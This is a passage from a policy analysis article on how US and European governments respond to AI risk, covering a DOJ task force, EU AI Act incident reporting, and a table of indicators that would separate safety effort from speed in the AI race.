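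A separate Justice Department task force focuses more clearly on enemies. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes its founding memorandum, which names misuse by foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. That focus would hardly cover the visa applications, since nobody misused the model.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called the AI companies' warnings of existential risk alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. So the administration seems to have accepted that AI can threaten American security through hackers and rivals, but some of its most senior members still reject the threat to humanity.

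Using ordinary law, Europe has gone further than American security officials, who have so far issued warnings and voluntary advice. The AI Act, a product safety law, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The European AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the act's definition of a serious incident covers the attack, so the case may fail.

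### What would show more safety instead of more speed

The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, unless the White House chief of staff extends them. Its report will be an early sign of which danger the administration wants to address, but later decisions about money and AI models will be more reliable evidence.

| Decision | Sign of more safety effort | Sign of more speed |
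|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents | A legal duty that covers a company's own systems acting unexpectedly | Voluntary reports, mainly of attacks by outsiders |
| New security money | Testing and control of American models | Military adoption and computing power |
| A model that fails a safety test | The government delays it although a Chinese rival is close | The government shortens or waives the review |
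| Test results | Legislators and independent researchers can examine them | The results stay secret |
| The channel with China | Each side reports failures of its own companies' systems | Each side uses it to accuse the other |
| Emergency powers | They expire unless Congress renews them | They have no end date |

Spending on AI safety needs to be compared with spending on promoting AI, because both can rise together. If both CAISI's budget and government spending on promoting AI rose tenfold, the balance between them would be the same as before, even though the larger CAISI budget would look like a success for the security approach.

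A rise in safety spending could also have other causes, such as the breaches of July 2026 or the Democrats' victory in November. European governments saw the same breaches, so if they increase their safety effort just as much without declaring an emergency, the security framing probably had little effect.

Delaying a model's release would be the strongest evidence that a government feared AI itself and not only China. Reporting rules and extra testing do little to slow a country in the race, so a government might adopt them in either case. Holding back an American model when a Chinese company was about to release a similar one would set the United States back, and a government that saw only China as the threat would have no reason to do it.
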